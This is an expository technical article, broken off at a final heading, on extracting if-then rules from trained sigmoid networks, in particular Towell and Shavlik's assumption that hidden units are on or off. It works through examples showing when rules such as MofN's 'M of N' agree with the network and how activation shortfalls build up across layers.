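# Treating sigmoid hidden units as on-or-off units when extracting rules from neural networks

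## Rule extraction and the assumption that hidden units are on or off

Rule extraction is the task of turning a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules that a person can read. It became a research topic in the late 1980s, when neural networks were doing well at recognising speech, reading handwriting and finding genes. Nobody could easily tell why a network had produced a given answer, because what it had learned was stored in too many weights to read. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin extracted rules from a network with about 3,000 links that identified promoters, the short stretches of DNA where the expression of a gene begins. A biologist can do little with 3,000 numbers but can use a page of rules about which nucleotide has to be at which position.

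Most of the early methods wrote rules for one unit at a time. A hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the outputs, can output any number between 0 and 1, but to write these rules the methods treated it as simply on or off.

### Sigmoid units

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction, from input units through one or more layers of hidden units to output units. Every link has a weight, and the signal on the link is the output of the sending unit times that weight. The receiving unit adds up its incoming signals and subtracts a number of its own, the bias. The result is its net input:

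net_i = Σ_j w_ij · a_j − θ_i

Here a_j is the activation (the output) of unit j, w_ij is the weight on the link from j to i, and θ_i is the bias of unit i. The unit then puts its net input through the logistic function, whose S-shaped curve gives sigmoid units their name:

a_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · net_i))

The factor s sets the slope of the curve and is normally 1. A net input of 0 gives an activation of exactly 0.5, so the weighted sum must exceed the bias for the activation to be above 0.5. A net input of 4 gives 0.98 and one of −4 gives 0.02, while a net input of 1 gives only 0.73. The curve never reaches 0 or 1. A unit is saturated on an input if its activation on that input is close to 0 or 1.

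Backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce the error at the output units. The usual error measures do not include the activations of the hidden units, so these can end up anywhere on the sigmoid curve.

### Taking the network apart, or only querying it

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, counted 81 distinct methods in 89 papers. One way they sort them is by how much of the inside of the network each method uses. A decompositional method derives rules for each hidden and output unit and then joins them, so that in the end the rules lead from the inputs to the outputs. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from the answers it gives. Trepan, the algorithm of Craven (1996), works like this: it puts queries to a trained network and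 grows a decision tree from the replies. Whether some hidden unit sits at 0.02 or at 0.6 during a query makes no difference to Trepan, which never looks. (Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.)

Whether hidden units are on or off matters a great deal for a decompositional method. Alexander and Mozer, who worked on unit-by-unit extraction from sigmoid units, describe it as converting continuous weights and activities into discrete, symbolic descriptions. Once a hidden unit has become a statement that is true or false, the rule for the next unit has to take that truth value as input, and an ordinary truth value can't be 0.6. El Mekkaoui and colleagues accordingly treat discrete activations as an assumption of decompositional methods in general.

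### The assumption as Towell and Shavlik gave it

Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from networks built with their KBANN procedure. KBANN takes a set of rules from textbooks or experts, which may be incomplete and partly wrong, and builds a network with the same structure. Each conclusion gets a unit, and each condition in a rule gets a heavily weighted link. KBANN also adds links with weights near zero so that the network can learn to include conditions the rules missed. Before training, this knowledge-based network gives the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation then corrects the network using examples, and rule extraction turns the corrected network into corrected rules.

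For that last step, the 1991 paper assumes that the units of a trained knowledge-based network are always either active, with an activation of about 1, or inactive, with an activation of about 0. Every hidden and output unit then amounts to a Boolean rule, and the remaining task is to find when that rule is true. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, repeat the assumption and add that it underlies most methods of rule extraction. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call the condition "activation bifurcation" and explain that it lets a threshold unit, which outputs exactly 1 when its net input is positive and exactly 0 otherwise, accurately stand in for the sigmoid unit.

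Towell and Shavlik defend the assumption differently in the two main papers. In 1991 they appeal to their own examination of trained networks, which is evidence about the networks that backpropagation actually produces. In 1993 they call the assumption "not particularly restrictive", because a slight modification of the logistic function makes the units approximate step functions. Steepening the sigmoid this way can make a network satisfy the assumption, but it produces a different network, and someone still has to check that the new network gives the same answers as the old one.

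### What the assumption buys

The net input of a unit Z with seven incoming links depends on seven activations, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1. The combinations of activations that turn Z on therefore form a region inside a seven-dimensional cube, and there is no obvious way to write such a region as a short rule.

If every sending unit is at 0 or 1, the product w · a is either w or 0, and the net input is the sum of the weights on links from active units, minus the bias. Z is on exactly when those weights add up to more than its bias, so there are 2^7 = 128 cases to consider instead of infinitely many. In Towell and Shavlik's problems the input units take only the values 0 and 1, so the assumption matters only for links from hidden units.

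A useful rule lists only a few of the seven links, whose weights guarantee that the sum exceeds the bias whatever the remaining links carry. For each unit, rule extraction therefore becomes a search for sets of weights that exceed the bias.

The logistic function's output is never negative, so a signal always has the sign of its weight. A link with a positive weight can therefore only push the unit towards on, and a link with a negative weight can only push it towards off. Towell and Shavlik conclude that positive links can enter a rule only as plain conditions ("B is true") and negative links only as negated ones ("E is not true"). Without that restriction, each of the seven senders could appear in a conjunction as true, as false or not at all, which makes 3^7 = 2,187 candidates. With it, each sender either appears in its one permitted form or is left out, which makes 2^7 = 128.

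The SUBSET method carries out this search directly. For each unit it looks for sets of positive links whose weights together exceed the bias. For each such set it then looks for the smallest groups of negative links heavy enough to cancel the surplus, and it writes a rule that is true when all of the positive set is on and none of the cancelling groups is completely on. One of the 1993 examples has a unit A with three links of equal positive weight, from B, C and D, and a fourth link, from E, with the negative of that weight. If the bias lies between one and two times the weight, four rules come out:

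- if B, C and D, then A
- if B, C and not E, then A
- if B, D and not E, then A
- if C, D and not E, then A

Towell and Shavlik noticed that lists like this one keep repeating a single idea. Any three of the four conditions will do, so one rule is enough: if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A. That observation led to their second method, MofN, which looks for rules of the form "M of these N conditions" from the start. (The 1991 paper has the letters the other way round and calls it NofM.)

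### A rule read off one unit

The 1991 paper illustrates MofN with a unit Z that has a bias of 10.9 and seven incoming links, one from each of A to G. MofN first groups links with similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average. The links from A, C and F then have a weight of 6.1 each, and those from B, D, E and G have 1.1 each. Assuming that each of A to G is either on or off makes the possible total inputs to Z easy to list.

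| How many of A, C, F are on | Sum with no light link on | Sum with all four light links on | Z (bias 10.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 | off |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | off |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 | on |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 | on |

One heavy link plus all the light ones gives 10.5, which is below the bias, while two heavy links alone give 12.2, which is above it. The four light links therefore never change the outcome, so MofN drops them and produces the rule "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z". SUBSET would need three rules for the same unit, one for each pair. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, works through the same cases with the bias rounded to 11 and gets the same rule, because any bias between 10.5 and 12.2 yields it. He calls the assumption the "Boolean constraint". The whole derivation depends on each link contributing either its full weight or nothing,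 and it fails if A, C and F have fractional activations.

With one heavy link and all the light ones on, Z's net input is −0.4, and at the normal slope of 1 its activation is 0.40. With only the two heavy links on, the net input is 1.3 and the activation is 0.79. Both activations are on the correct side of 0.5, so the rule describes Z correctly. Neither is close to 0 or 1, though, and in the first case a unit further up would receive 40 per cent of a link's weight where the rule implies no signal. Raising the slope to 5 would move the two activations to 0.12 and above 0.99. A clean rule for a unit therefore does not mean that the unit is saturated, but Z is an illustration, not a measured unit, so it gives no evidence of how often the problem occurs.

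MofN includes a step of this kind. After dropping the groups that do not matter, it freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, with the slope set to 5 or more in the 1993 version. The 1991 paper explains that the network has to be adjusted to reflect the assumption that its units are Boolean. MofN therefore partly creates the condition it relies on. SUBSET has no such step and uses the biases from the original training.

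Dropping light links can cause errors, although it does not for Z. If Z's bias were 10.4, one heavy link and all four light ones would turn Z on, but "2 of {A, C, F}" would be false, which is an error of omission. Towell and Shavlik attribute most errors of extracted rules to the cumulative effect of low-weight links that the rules leave out. These errors can occur even when every unit is perfectly saturated, so it is hard to attribute a rule set's mistakes to the on-or-off assumption alone.

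Even with this assumption, the search is slow, because the number of possible sets of links doubles with each additional link, and the promoter network has 228 input units. Practical versions of SUBSET therefore cut the search short and lose some accuracy. MofN handles links in groups, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links.

### Who else relied on it

Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, confirms that subset-style methods need hidden units with a hard threshold or a logistic function that approximates one. It is less clear than the literature sometimes suggests which of the earliest methods fit this description.

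By most accounts, LiMin Fu's rule-extraction method assumes that hidden units are on or off. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, presented the KT algorithm, which handles networks with one or several layers, and tested it on the detection of wind shear by infrared sensors. It produces confirming rules, which support a conclusion, and disconfirming rules, which count against it. Towell and Shavlik describe SUBSET as fundamentally similar to Fu's method, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify KT as a decompositional, subset-type method. Fu (1994), in *Rule generation from neural networks*, gave formal definitions for interpreting a network in symbolic form and proved the interpretation algorithm sound. That proof holds relative to its definitions and cannot establish what activation values the hidden units of a particular trained network take.

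It is less clear whether the rule-extraction method for medical diagnosis that Saito and Nakano published in 1988 treats hidden units as on or off. Towell and Shavlik name it alongside Fu's as a forerunner of SUBSET. Yet in their survey of related work they report that Saito and Nakano looked at the input/output behaviour of trained networks and formed rules leading straight from inputs to outputs, and Al Iqbal classifies the method as pedagogical for much the same reason. If that description is right, the method shared SUBSET's search through combinations but did not need the hidden units to be on or off. The search was still unwieldy, producing more than 400 rules for one of the 23 output units even with a limit of four conditions per rule. Accounts of Stephen Gallant's method, also from 1988, differ in a similar way. Shavlik groups it with the searches for ways to exceed a unit's threshold,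 while Al Iqbal describes it as a procedure for testing combinations of input values against the network.

In a note to the 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik themselves name some exceptions, including a method that Bochereau and Bourgine proposed in 1990 and most methods for extracting fuzzy rules, such as Berenji's from 1991. Fuzzy methods need not round an activation of 0.6 to 0 or 1, because in fuzzy logic a statement can be true to a degree.

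### The separate assumption that units keep their meaning

Both papers assume that hidden units are on or off, and also that training does not significantly change what a unit means. In a knowledge-based network, each hidden unit starts with a name from the original rules. In the promoter network, for example, one unit stands for "minus35", a site where a protein binds to the DNA. If the unit still detects that site after training, the extracted rule can use the same name, and a biologist can compare the rule with the original.

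The two assumptions can fail independently. A unit may be fully saturated on every example but have drifted to detecting something else. The extracted rules would then still reproduce the network's answers, but with a misleading label for that unit. A unit may also keep responding to its original site but with activations around 0.6, so its label is correct but it is unclear whether to treat it as true or false. Only the on-or-off assumption affects whether the rules compute what the network computes.

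In 1991 Towell and Shavlik attributed both assumptions to almost every method of rule extraction. This can hardly be true of the assumption that hidden units keep their meanings during training, since the hidden units of a network that starts from random weights have no initial meanings. The 1993 paper describes only the on-or-off assumption as widely used. For another DNA task, Towell and colleagues added hidden units to a knowledge-based network. These units corresponded to no rule and began with weights near zero, so the researchers labelled each one by the region of DNA it covered. The units had no prior meaning to preserve, but they still had to behave like threshold units before MofN could extract rules from them.

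Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings of units were usually quite stable in the networks they examined, but noted that work by Richard Sutton in 1986 suggests this may not hold in general. They also report that a unit's meaning is likely to drift when the original rules lack a term that the task requires, because training tends to adapt an existing unit to represent the missing term while the unit keeps its old name.

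## When the on-or-off reading of a single unit is correct

A rule for a hidden unit rounds both the incoming activations and the unit's own activation to 0 or 1. Rounding the unit's own activation cannot make the rule wrong about that unit, as long as "on" means an activation above 0.5. Rounding the incoming activations can, and whether it does depends on the unit's weights and bias as much as on how saturated the sending units are.

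### How much net input saturation takes

Solving the logistic function for the net input gives

net = (1/s) · ln(a / (1 − a))

At the normal slope of 1, a net input of 2.94 gives an activation of 0.95, and a net input of 4.60 gives 0.99. The curve is symmetrical, so −2.94 gives 0.05 and −4.60 gives 0.01.

These numbers are meaningful only in relation to a unit's weights. In the MofN example, unit Z has a bias of 10.9, three heavy links with weights of 6.1 each, and the rule "2 of {A, C, F}". Two heavy links sum to 12.2, which exceeds the bias by only 1.3. They would have to sum to 13.84 for the unit's activation to reach 0.95.

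Towell and Shavlik describe rule extraction as looking for inputs that give a unit an activation near one, but they search for sets of weights whose sum exceeds the bias, which corresponds to an activation above 0.5. The two searches are equivalent only if the unit never has an intermediate activation. If "on" meant at least 0.95, the three heavy links would give the rule "3 of {A, C, F}" instead of "2 of {A, C, F}". The lower standard makes sense for an output unit, because Towell and Shavlik count an example as correctly classified when every output is within 0.5 of the right value. They also let training stop once every training example is within 0.20 of its target, which corresponds to a net input with a magnitude of at least 1.39 at the output units. Hidden units have no targets, so this stopping rule doesn't directly limit their activations.

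### Slope and weights are interchangeable

The slope s multiplies the whole net input, so it can move inside the brackets:

s · (Σ_j w_j · a_j − θ) = Σ_j (s · w_j) · a_j − s · θ

A unit with a slope of 5 therefore computes the same function as a unit with a slope of 1 and weights and bias five times as large. Thimm, Moerland and Fiesler, in *The Interchangeability of Learning Rate and Gain in Backpropagation Neural Networks*, proved that the equivalence holds throughout training if the learning rate (the size of the training steps) is also adjusted. A network with slope s, weights w and learning rate η gives the same outputs as a network with slope 1, weights s·w and learning rate s²·η, if both are trained on the same examples in the same order. The proof first shows, layer by layer, that the two networks produce equal activations. It then shows that after each training step the weights of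 the second network are still s times those of the first.

Saturation cannot be judged from the slope alone. A network with the ordinary slope and large weights can be just as saturated as one with a steep slope and small weights. Thimm and colleagues point out that raising the slope to approach a hard threshold is similar to multiplying the weights by a constant greater than one. They add that a threshold can replace the sigmoid at the end of training if performance does not suffer, which has to be checked for each network. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000) note in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* that the sigmoid would need an infinite slope to become an exact step.

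Steepening a unit does not change whether it is on for a given set of inputs, because multiplying its net input by 5 does not change its sign. Steepening Z therefore does not make the rule for Z more accurate, but steepening A, C and F does, because it moves Z's inputs closer to 0 and 1.

### A condition for agreement

Let b_j be the activation a_j rounded to 0 or 1, and let d_j be its distance from saturation, the smaller of a_j and 1 − a_j. The rounded net input is

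R = Σ_j w_j · b_j − θ

If a rule takes account of all the unit's links, it is true exactly when R is positive. The unit is on exactly when its actual net input is positive. The two net inputs differ by Σ_j w_j · (a_j − b_j), and each term of that sum has the size |w_j| · d_j. The whole difference can't be larger than all these sizes added together, so the rule and the unit must agree whenever

|R| > Σ_j |w_j| · d_j

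The left side is how far the rounded sum is above or below the bias, and the right side is the most that rounding could have changed the sum. This derivation and the numbers calculated from it below are original arithmetic and do not come from the papers on rule extraction.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it adds up the rounding errors as if they all moved the sum towards the bias, and often they don't. Suppose A and C are at 0.85 and F is at 0.3. Rounding A and C up adds 1.83 to Z's sum, and rounding F down subtracts 1.83. The actual sum is therefore 12.2, the same as the rounded one, and the rule is right. The condition still fails, because the errors have a total size of 3.66 and the margin is only 1.3. The actual sum can also be further from the bias than the rounded one. With A and C at 1 and F at 0.4, the actual sum is 14.64, while the rounded sum is 12.2.

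The condition is useful when only a limit on the activations is known, for instance that no hidden unit in the network is ever more than 0.05 from 0 or 1. Anyone who has the actual activations can calculate the net input instead. Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by the same number multiplies both sides of the condition equally, so large weights into a unit do not by themselves make its rule safer.

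### The 2-of-3 unit with fractional inputs

Once MofN has dropped the light links, Z depends only on A, C and F. Two sets of activations are enough to make Z's rule wrong in both directions.

- A and C are at 0.85 and F is at 0. The sum is 6.1 × 1.7 = 10.37, which is below the bias, so Z is off with an activation of 0.37. The rule counts two true conditions and is true, which is an error of commission.
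- A is at 1, and C and F are at 0.45. The sum is 6.1 × 1.9 = 11.59, so Z is on with an activation of 0.67. The rule counts one true condition and is false, which is an error of omission.

In the first case, A and C each have a net input of about 1.7 and an activation of 0.85, which most people would readily call "on". In the second case, two units are barely off, but together they contribute nearly as much as one fully active unit.

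How much fractional activation Z can tolerate depends on how many of its conditions are true. The limits in this table account only for errors that push the sum towards the bias, so they are less strict than the general condition.

| How many of A, C, F round to 1 | Rounded net input | Rule is sure to be right if every distance from saturation is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.9 | no limit needed |
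| 1 | −4.8 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 0.404 |

The row for two true conditions leaves by far the least room for error. If F is 0, the rule fails once A and C both fall below 0.893. At a slope of 1, each needs a net input of about 2.13 to stay above 0.893.

Much of this fragility comes from the value of the bias. Any bias between 6.1 and 12.2 gives the rule "2 of {A, C, F}" for the three heavy links, and 10.9 is towards the top of that range. With a bias of 9.15, the midpoint, the rule would stay correct as long as every input was less than 0.25 away from 0 or 1. Two units with the same rule can therefore differ greatly in their tolerance for unsaturated inputs. Towell and Shavlik considered retraining the bias unnecessary in this example. That is true if the inputs are 0 or 1, but keeping the bias at 10.9 leaves the margin at 1.3.

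The original unit, which still has its four light links, tolerates smaller deviations from 0 and 1. With A and all four light senders fully on, the sum is 10.5, which is 0.4 short of the bias. If C and F are at 0.04 instead of 0, they add 0.49 and Z turns on, although the rule's condition is false. An activation of 0.04 is saturated by most standards, so saturation alone is not enough. How close the activations must be to 0 or 1 depends on the smallest margin of the unit that receives them.

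### Longer rules need more saturation

The same reasoning gives a general limit for rules of the form "M of these N conditions" when all N links have the same weight. When M conditions are true, the M active senders may all fall short of 1. When only M − 1 are true, the other N − M + 1 senders may all be somewhat above 0. A bias can separate these two cases only if every sender's distance from saturation is below 1/(N + 1), whatever M is. This limit is 0.25 for three conditions and 0.091 for ten. To meet it, each sender needs a net input larger in size than ln N at a slope of 1, which is 1.10 for three conditions and 2.30 for ten. These limits assume the best possible bias. A badly placed bias makes them stricter, as it does for Z.

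Researchers who tried to build discrete behaviour into sigmoid networks arrived at similar requirements. They used recurrent networks, in which the outputs of units return as inputs at the next step, to implement finite-state machines, which move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. Carrasco and colleagues divide each unit's output range into a low interval, a high interval and a forbidden interval in between, which they compare to the valid signal levels of digital electronics. They then use worst-case bounds to choose weights that guarantee the correct behaviour. *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) also uses a worst-case analysis to relate the strength of the weights to the largest network that is certain to work. So sigmoid units can do exact discrete computation without an infinite slope. But in this work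 a person sets the weights for that purpose, whereas rule extraction has to use the weights that backpropagation produced, and nothing in ordinary training enforces a forbidden interval.

Extraction can also take the uncertainty into account. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) proposed an extraction method and proved it sound in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*. Later researchers took from it the idea of a minimum activation above which a unit counts as active. A link from an active unit then contributes at least its weight times that minimum. For the three heavy links of Z, with inactive senders at 0, this bound would allow the rule "2 of {A, C, F}" only if the minimum were above 0.893.

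### Why the first hidden layer is exempt

If all of a unit's inputs are exactly 0 or 1, every distance from saturation is zero. The right side of the condition is then zero, and the rule agrees with the unit for any margin. A net input of exactly 0 is a tie, which can be settled by convention. The unit itself need not be saturated, because the rule only has to be correct about which side of 0.5 the unit's output is on.

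This applies to much of the promoter network, whose inputs are binary. The textbook rules give four alternative patterns of nucleotides for the "minus35" site, and KBANN builds a unit for each. Those units take their inputs directly from the DNA sequence, so the assumption that hidden units are either on or off doesn't affect their rules. It can affect the rules for the "contact" unit, which combines "minus35" with a second binding site, because that unit's inputs are the activations of other hidden units.

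The on-or-off reading of a single unit is correct only if the rule accounts for every link that can change the outcome, since dropping links with small weights reintroduces errors. The inputs must also be binary, so a measurement such as blood pressure has to be cut into ranges first. Even then, the reading is correct only for that unit, because the output it passes to the next unit may be a fraction.

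Within those limits, searching for sets of weights whose sum exceeds the bias is exact, and the search is still used. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) describes a recursive procedure that finds all subsets of weights whose sum exceeds the negative of the bias. (TELL adds its bias where Towell and Shavlik subtract theirs.) The procedure first sorts the weights in descending order so that it does not have to try every combination.

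### Exact extraction from true threshold units

Each unit in a network of threshold units outputs exactly one of two values, so every layer has the advantage that binary inputs give the first hidden layer. No outputs need rounding, and rules for single units can be joined without any loss.

In *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks* (2007), Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger showed how to do this for units that output +1 or −1. For each unit they look for minimal "coalitions", sets of active inputs that turn the unit on whatever the other inputs are. In one of their examples, unit G has a threshold of 4 and weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5 from C, D, E and F. E and F form a coalition because even with C and D at −1, the sum is 3 + 5 − 1 − 2 = 5. The only other minimal coalition is C, D and F. The search adds the heaviest inputs first. It stops extending a set once that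 set is a coalition, and it skips lighter alternatives when even the heavier ones can't reach the threshold. The mirror image of this search finds "oppositions", sets that are sure to keep a unit off.

The method then replaces each hidden unit in a rule with its coalitions, or with its oppositions where the rule requires the unit to be off, until only input units remain. For G, the resulting formula requires exactly one of the two network inputs, A and B, to be active. Bader and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete, so the final formula is true for exactly those inputs that turn the output unit on.

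The drawback of the search is its running time. A unit with 20 equal weights and a threshold of 0 already has 184,756 minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing 10 of the 20 inputs. In tests on random units, the search visited only a small part of the possible sets, but the number it visited still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, shorten the rules by looking for familiar patterns first. Their algorithm sorts the weights and tests whether the unit is a chain of nested "and" and "or" conditions or an M-of-N rule. A set of links passes the M-of-N test if the M lightest weights together reach the threshold and the M − 1 heaviest do not. The three heavy links of Z pass for M = 2, since the two lightest add up to 12.2, above the threshold of 10.9, and the heaviest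 is 6.1, below it. If neither pattern fits, the algorithm splits the problem into two cases, with the heaviest input on in one and off in the other, and starts again on each. Running it by hand on all seven links of Z gives "A and (C or F), or C and F", which is equivalent to the 2-of-3 rule and leaves out the light links without any approximation.

This algorithm also takes exponential time in the worst case. Liu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input turns on the output of a threshold network with one hidden layer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is NP-hard even with two hidden units if the weights can be large integers. Suppose one unit turns on when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches some number b, the other turns on when the same sum reaches b + 1, and the output is on only if the first unit is on and the second is off. Finding an input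 that turns the output on then means finding a set of weights that adds up to exactly b, which is a well-known hard problem.

Both groups had to make the units in sigmoid networks behave more like threshold units before they could use these methods. Bader and colleagues repeatedly doubled the weights during training, which is equivalent to doubling the slope, as shown above. Liu and colleagues built a separate threshold network from the trained weights for their probabilistic rules, and they describe the probabilities their algorithm gives for sigmoid networks as approximate.

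## How errors grow from one layer to the next

A hidden unit with an activation of 0.74 counts as on, so a rule that is true for it is correct. In the rule for a unit in the next layer, that activation counts as 1, but the unit itself receives only 74 per cent of the link's weight. As with the 2-of-3 unit, such shortfalls can keep the unit off even though its rule is true. The units above it then receive an activation below 0.5, which rounds to 0 although the rule's value is 1. Alexander and Mozer also warn about passing such rounded outputs upwards.

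### When a whole rule set agrees with its network

The single-unit condition compares a unit's rounded margin with the largest change that rounding could have made to its sum. If the condition holds at every unit for a given input, the whole rule set agrees with the network on that input. The proof proceeds level by level, starting from the inputs. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, define a unit's level as the length of the longest path from it to an input unit, so the units that feed into it always have lower levels.

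1. The inputs are exactly 0 or 1, so their activations equal their truth values.
2. Suppose that every rule up to some level is true exactly when its unit is on. The truth values that enter a rule on the next level are then the rounded activations of its senders.
3. That rule is true exactly when the rounded net input is positive. By the single-unit condition, the actual net input has the same sign, so the rule agrees with its unit.
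4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 reaches the output units.

The argument requires rules that account for every link, and it covers one input at a time. It also helps locate mistakes. If the rules and the network give different answers on some input, there must be a unit whose rule is wrong while every rule beneath it is right, and the single-unit condition must fail at that unit. However, a wrong rule does not always change the final answer. The unit can feed a disjunction ("this or that") that another condition already turns on, in which case the answer stays the same.

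This proof and the calculations below are original arithmetic, except where a source is named.

### The weights that KBANN starts with

KBANN's networks are convenient for studying these errors because their weights follow a simple formula before training. Each plain condition in a rule gets a link of weight ω, and each negated condition gets a link of weight −ω. The bias is (P − ½)ω for a conjunction with P plain conditions and ω/2 for a disjunction. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which they found to work well in practice, so a conjunction with two plain conditions has a bias of 6 and a disjunction has a bias of 2.

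When several rules share a conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and adds another unit that joins them as a disjunction. It does this because a single unit could not keep the rules' conditions separate. If one rule needs conditions 1 to 3 and another needs 4 to 7, no bias would let a single unit accept each set but reject a mixture such as 1, 3, 4 and 7.

These biases lie midway between the closest cases. A conjunction receives ω/2 more than its bias when all its conditions are true, and ω/2 less when one is false. At a weight of ω = 4, the net inputs are 2 and −2, which give activations of 0.881 and 0.119. So even a unit with perfectly binary inputs is already about 0.12 away from 1 or 0 in these cases.

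For these units, ω cancels out of the single-unit condition, because in the closest cases the margin is ω/2 and every link has a weight of size ω. The rule is sure to be right if the senders' distances from saturation add up to less than ½. A larger weight helps only by making those distances smaller.

### A tree of two-condition rules

In this example, seven rules combine eight inputs. Four rules each combine two inputs, two rules combine those results in pairs, and the last rule combines the remaining two results. The final conclusion is true only if all eight inputs are on. Larger trees of the same kind have more layers. The table gives the activation at each layer when every input is on.

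| Layer | Weight 4 | Weight 6 | Weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.919 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 0.480 | 0.884 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.833 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.730 | 0.973 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.441 | 0.972 |

At a weight of 4, a second-layer unit receives 4 × (0.881 + 0.881) − 6 = 1.05, so its output is 0.740. A third-layer unit then receives 4 × (0.740 + 0.740) − 6 = −0.08 and is off, even though every condition beneath it is true. At a weight of 6, the same failure occurs at the sixth layer.

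In the weight-4 tree, the activation is 0.104 by the fourth layer and 0.006 by the fifth. Those units are well saturated, but near 0 when they should be near 1. Measuring only the units near the output would therefore make the network seem to satisfy the on-or-off assumption, even though the error began two layers below.

The three-layer tree also shows that high average fidelity can hide an error. SUBSET would correctly extract a conjunction of two conditions from each of the tree's seven units, and combining these rules would give "if all eight inputs are on, then true". But the network's output never exceeds 0.480, so it is never on. The rules still agree with the network on 255 of the 256 possible inputs, a fidelity of 99.6 per cent. They disagree only when all eight inputs are on, which is the only case where the rules give a positive answer.

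Above a weight of about 7.2, the activation in such a tree settles at a level well above 0.5 instead of collapsing. The activation a can settle only where

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−ω(2a − 1.5)))

has a solution above 0.5, and for smaller weights there is none. At a weight of 7.2 the activation settles at about 0.93. Setting the slope to 5 with weights of 4 is equivalent to a weight of 20, at which every layer has an activation above 0.9999. The slope that MofN uses would therefore remove this error from a freshly built tree.

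Depth does less damage when each rule combines one hidden unit with one network input, because the input contributes its full weight. At a weight of 4, the activations in successive layers are 0.881, 0.821, 0.783 and 0.756, and they keep falling towards 0.5 without crossing it. Every rule is right however long the chain is, but the later units are hardly saturated.

The calculation for the tree extends to any mixture of conjunctions, disjunctions and negated conditions. Suppose no unit has more than n heavily weighted links and the light ones are zero. Suppose also that some distance d satisfies

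1 / (1 + e^(ω(½ − nd))) ≤ d

If a unit has n links of weight ω and all its inputs are within d of their correct values, 0 or 1, its net input is at least ω(½ − nd) from zero on the correct side. If ω is large enough, the unit's own activation is also within d of its correct value. The same argument then applies to the next layer, so a network of any depth will agree with its rules. The weight must be at least about 7.2 for two links per unit, 8.4 for three, 9.7 for five and 11.5 for ten.

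### Near misses that add up

Unsaturated units that are off can cause the opposite error. Suppose five rules share a conclusion and each is one condition short of being true. Their units have activations of 0.119 instead of 0. At a weight of 4, the disjunction above them receives 4 × 5 × 0.119 = 2.38. This exceeds its bias of 2, so it turns on with an activation of 0.595, even though none of the five rules is true and the conclusion should be false. With four such rules, the disjunction barely stays off, at 0.477.

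Conjunctions have the same limit. A conjunction with five conditions, each supplied by a hidden unit with an activation of 0.881, has an activation of 0.405, so it is off when it should be on. At a weight of 4, both kinds of unit can fail as early as the second layer when five or more hidden units feed into them.

Changing the bias reduces one error but increases the other, as an earlier version of KBANN illustrates. *Analytical Learning Discussion (4 of 4)* (Wang, 2000), a set of lecture slides on the 1990 paper that introduced the method, shows an example network with weights of 3 and biases of 3.7 for a conjunction of two conditions and 0.7 for a disjunction. These biases are low relative to the weights, so the signal in the all-true tree survives seven layers and fails at the eighth, even though the weight is smaller than 4. But a conjunction with one condition missing has an activation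 of 0.332, and one such near miss is enough to turn on a disjunction, giving it an activation of 0.573, whereas with the later settings it takes five.

### The promoter and splice-junction rules

The arithmetic for the artificial tree also applies to the rules that Towell and Shavlik used for DNA. In their promoter rules, "minus35", "minus10" (the second binding site) and "conformation" (a condition on the shape of the DNA) each have four alternative patterns. "Promoter" requires both "conformation" and "contact", and "contact" requires both binding sites. The rules therefore form four layers above the DNA sequence.

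A sequence satisfies these rules with the least possible support when it matches a single pattern for each of the three features. With a weight of 4 and the light links left out, such a sequence produces the following activations.

| Unit | Activation |
|---|---|
| minus35 | 0.923 |
| minus10 | 0.821 |
| conformation | 0.821 |
| contact | 0.727 |
| promoter | 0.547 |

The output is correctly on, but barely, and only because the minus35 patterns overlap. A sequence that matches one of them is at most one letter short of at least two others, and those near misses raise "minus35" from 0.821 to 0.923. Without this accidental overlap, the promoter unit would be at 0.46. No sequence that the rules reject can push the output above 0.48. The starting network therefore agrees with the promoter rules on every sequence, although for some sequences the margin is very small. Towell and Shavlik's data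 would not have exposed the problem, because the original rules classify none of their 106 examples as promoters.

The rules for their other DNA task, recognising splice junctions, can fail outright. Splice junctions are the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's sequence. One rule recognises the start of such a stretch by nine letters in a row, with a choice of two letters at two of the positions, provided that no "stop" pattern occurs at certain nearby positions. There are nine possible stop patterns, each three letters long.

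The sequence GTCAGGTAAGT contains the nine required letters and no stop pattern, so the rule is true. But three stop patterns are each only one letter short of a match, which gives the stop unit an activation of 0.37. The two positions that allow a choice of letters have their own hidden units, and if these also start with weights of 4, each contributes 0.881 instead of 1. Together, these shortfalls and the partial stop signal leave the output at 0.40, which is off. The error arises within only three layers, on a sequence that matches the textbook pattern exactly.

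### What proofs about constructed networks guarantee

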